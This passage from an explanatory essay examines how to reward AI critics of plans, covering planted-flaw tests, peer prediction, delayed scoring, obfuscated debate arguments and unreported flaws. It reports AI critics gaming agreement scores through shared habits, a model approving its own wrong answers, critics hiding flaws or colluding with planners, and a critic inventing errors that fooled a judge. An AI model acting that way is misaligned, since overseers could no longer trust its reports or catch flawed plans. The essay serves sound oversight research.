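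The estimate depends on planted flaws being as hard to find as real ones, which can be tested using DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. If they found the same share of real vulnerabilities as planted ones, as error seeding assumes, there would be 18 ÷ (54 ÷ 63) = 21 real vulnerabilities, with three still unfound. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real finds, which would leave about four unfound.

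Three or four is hard to believe for 24 widely used software projects. One of them was curl, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release the following year. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the contest asked the systems to examine only particular changes to curl. But there are several other signs that the planted flaws were easier to find:

- Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. All the projects came from a Google service that fuzzes free software continuously, so most of the real flaws that are this easy to find had probably gone already.
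- In three of the projects, the organisers made most of the planted flaws easy to find on purpose, because they wanted to test repairs.
- Thirty of the planted flaws were in recent changes, and the systems knew which lines had changed. Those changes ran to between 163 and 1,407 lines, in software that could be millions of lines long.
- A few planted flaws were artificial back doors labelled with the word "flag".

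The planted flaws also differed from the real ones in programming language. Of the 63 planted flaws, 40 were in C programs and 23 in Java, while 12 of the 18 real flaws found were in Java. DARPA (2025) reported that 22 planted flaws and only one real one were found in the semifinal a year earlier, compared with one real flaw for every three planted ones in the final. The two rounds used different challenges, but a ratio that varies this much is a poor basis for an estimate.

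If real flaws were half as easy to find as planted ones, the 25 real finds would mean there were about 58 real flaws, 33 of them still hidden. Nobody knows whether half is the right figure. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand instead of reusing real ones that had already been found and fixed, because the systems' language models might have been trained on text about those.

The problem is worse for a plan. To plant a flaw like the one in step 31, the hospital would need to know that a certain kind of training fails, which it doesn't know. It can plant only flaws someone already understands, and hope that a critic who searches hard for those also notices the others. The research proposals that Ho and colleagues altered show how misleading a test with obvious planted flaws can be.

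### Agreement among critics

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest opinions that nobody can check. It rewards each critic by how well that critic's report predicts another's.

Suppose two critics examine step 31 separately, and there is a 50% chance that it is flawed. A critic sees signs of trouble 80% of the time if the step is flawed and 20% of the time if it is sound. A critic who sees signs of trouble should then think it 80% likely that the step is flawed, so the chance that the other critic also sees them is

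(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%

If he sees no signs, there is a 32% chance that the other critic sees them. The hospital asks each critic only whether the step is flawed. It turns a "yes" into a 68% prediction that the other will say yes, and a "no" into a 32% prediction. It scores that prediction against the other critic's answer, using the same proper scoring rule that rewards a critic for stating honest probabilities.

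| What the critics do | Average score for each |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 |
| One reports the opposite of what he saw | 0.65 for him |
| Both say yes about every step | 0.90 |
| Both say no about every step | 0.90 |

A critic earns the most by being honest if the other critic is honest too. Nitpicking doesn't help, because another critic is unlikely to call the same trivial point a flaw. But both critics earn more if they ignore the plan and always give the same answer. The hospital also needs to know figures such as the 80% and 20% in advance, and nobody has reliable figures for AI critics of plans.

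AI critics could reach the same result unintentionally. Suppose two copies of a model both object to all steps longer than 50 words and no others. They always agree, so each scores 0.90, even though a step's length is no evidence of a flaw. Training on this score would favour any habit the copies share, whether or not it relates to flaws.

Using models from different developers may not help enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a grading model called Jev was confident and wrong. The middle verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. None of the juries of models tested was clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any set of questions.

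Training can also create errors that several judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model learned from its own judgements of its answers. After training, it approved 91% of its wrong answers, up from 65%, while its accuracy on new questions hardly changed. Its wrong answers also fooled other judges. If several AI critics approved a plan from a planner trained this way, a hospital could easily mistake their shared error for independent confirmation.

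Letting critics discuss their answers carries a similar risk. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, an outnumbered member was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern was reversed in more varied panels. It is therefore probably worth collecting each critic's view separately before any discussion, and choosing critics that differ as much as possible.

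### Waiting to see what happens

The hospital could hold back the critic's reward for a year and then see whether the nurses are skipping the medication checks. The critic would get nothing for nitpicks, because they don't lead to failures, or for a persuasive warning about a failure that never happened.

A human critic might accept waiting a year to be paid, since at 8% interest $100 in a year is worth about $93 today. But developers train an AI critic by scoring many thousands of critiques in successive rounds, and a year per round is far too slow. They would probably have replaced the model by the time the scores arrived.

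Developers could score a critic on old plans whose outcomes they already know. But the critic might have read about those outcomes, and many flaws won't show up in the outcomes because people will have fixed them before they caused harm.

Prevented failures cause a worse problem. If the reviewer believes the warning about step 31 and changes the training, the failure never appears, and the critic looks wrong because he persuaded her. Suppose the critic thinks the video has a 60% chance of causing trouble and classroom training a 5% chance. The reviewer switches to classroom training if he puts the video's risk at 20% or more, and after a year she scores his stated probability against what happened.

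| Stated chance of trouble | Reviewer's response | Actual chance of trouble | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps the video | 60% | 0.40 |
| 20% | Switches to classroom training | 5% | 0.93 |
| 60% (honest) | Switches to classroom training | 5% | 0.65 |

The scoring rule normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards the critic for understating the risk, because his warning changes the outcome it predicts.

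The reviewer could score only the warnings she ignores. Then the critic's record would depend only on the objections she found least convincing. If he also earned a bonus when an ignored warning came true, he would do best to describe real flaws unconvincingly, so that she ignored them.

To test the critic's claim, the hospital could use the video on half its wards, chosen at random, and classroom training on the others, then compare the two groups after a year. The reviewer would learn whether the critic was right, however persuasive he had been. But if he was right, patients on half the wards would have faced the risk. The method also doesn't work for a step that happens only once, such as erasing the old database.

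### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Sometimes a critic can tell that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose the planner says the hospital's move will take three days and supports this with 1,000 small time estimates. Similar moves have taken a week, so the critic is confident that the total is wrong, but each estimate looks reasonable.

Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater can split a claim into smaller ones, only one of them false, so that neither side could find the false one in a practical amount of time.

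In one example, a dishonest debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A quick test can show that it isn't, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. The debater divides the possible values of the smallest factor into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that the factor isn't there. The critic knows that exactly one of these statements is false, but has only a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

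American courts require people who object to settlements to give specific grounds. A similar rule for critics would make this critic lose, because it would exclude true warnings that the critic can't make specific, as well as vague complaints.

In the 2025 proposal, the critic gives a probability for each small claim instead of naming the false one. In this example, it would give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. That implies one expected mistake, which is enough to make the whole argument fail. The planner may dispute any of the probabilities, but it doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. In the full version, the debaters earn rewards in every round.

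The guarantee covers only arguments that still hold when the probabilities are slightly off. A plan that one small misjudgement can ruin may not qualify. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models to play the whole game, using questions about long texts whose answers the researchers could check. They report that the incentives failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

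The reviewer can use part of the idea without any training. She can accept an objection to the whole schedule, accompanied by a probability and the records of similar moves, and ask the planner to explain why this move should be faster.

### Flaws that the critic does not report

A critic may also detect a flaw without explaining it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues compared how well language models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws in critiques. Even their largest models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they could not or did not express. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

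Newer critics show similar gaps and sometimes reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. The DeepMind team's critic was slow to learn to convince a judge of the right verdict, but it learned to give accurate verdicts when that was its only task.

The hospital can look for such gaps by asking the critic, in a separate session, how likely each of the 60 steps is to be flawed. If the critic gives step 31 a 70% chance but has filed no objection to it, the reviewer knows to ask about that step. This should help when the critic has trouble explaining a flaw, but not when it hides the flaw in both sessions.

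Developers have to consider that the critic may collude with the planner, particularly when the two are copies of one model. The DeepMind team warns that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that AI systems that already had harmful aims could easily work together to fool the judge. A reviewer can't distinguish a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw in step 31 from one that found nothing wrong with it.

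The team tried a mild version of this by telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. At first the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded that plainly wrong solutions were right. With further training, the solver ignored its instruction and solved the problems correctly. Training did not correct the critic, which invented arithmetic errors that the judge believed.
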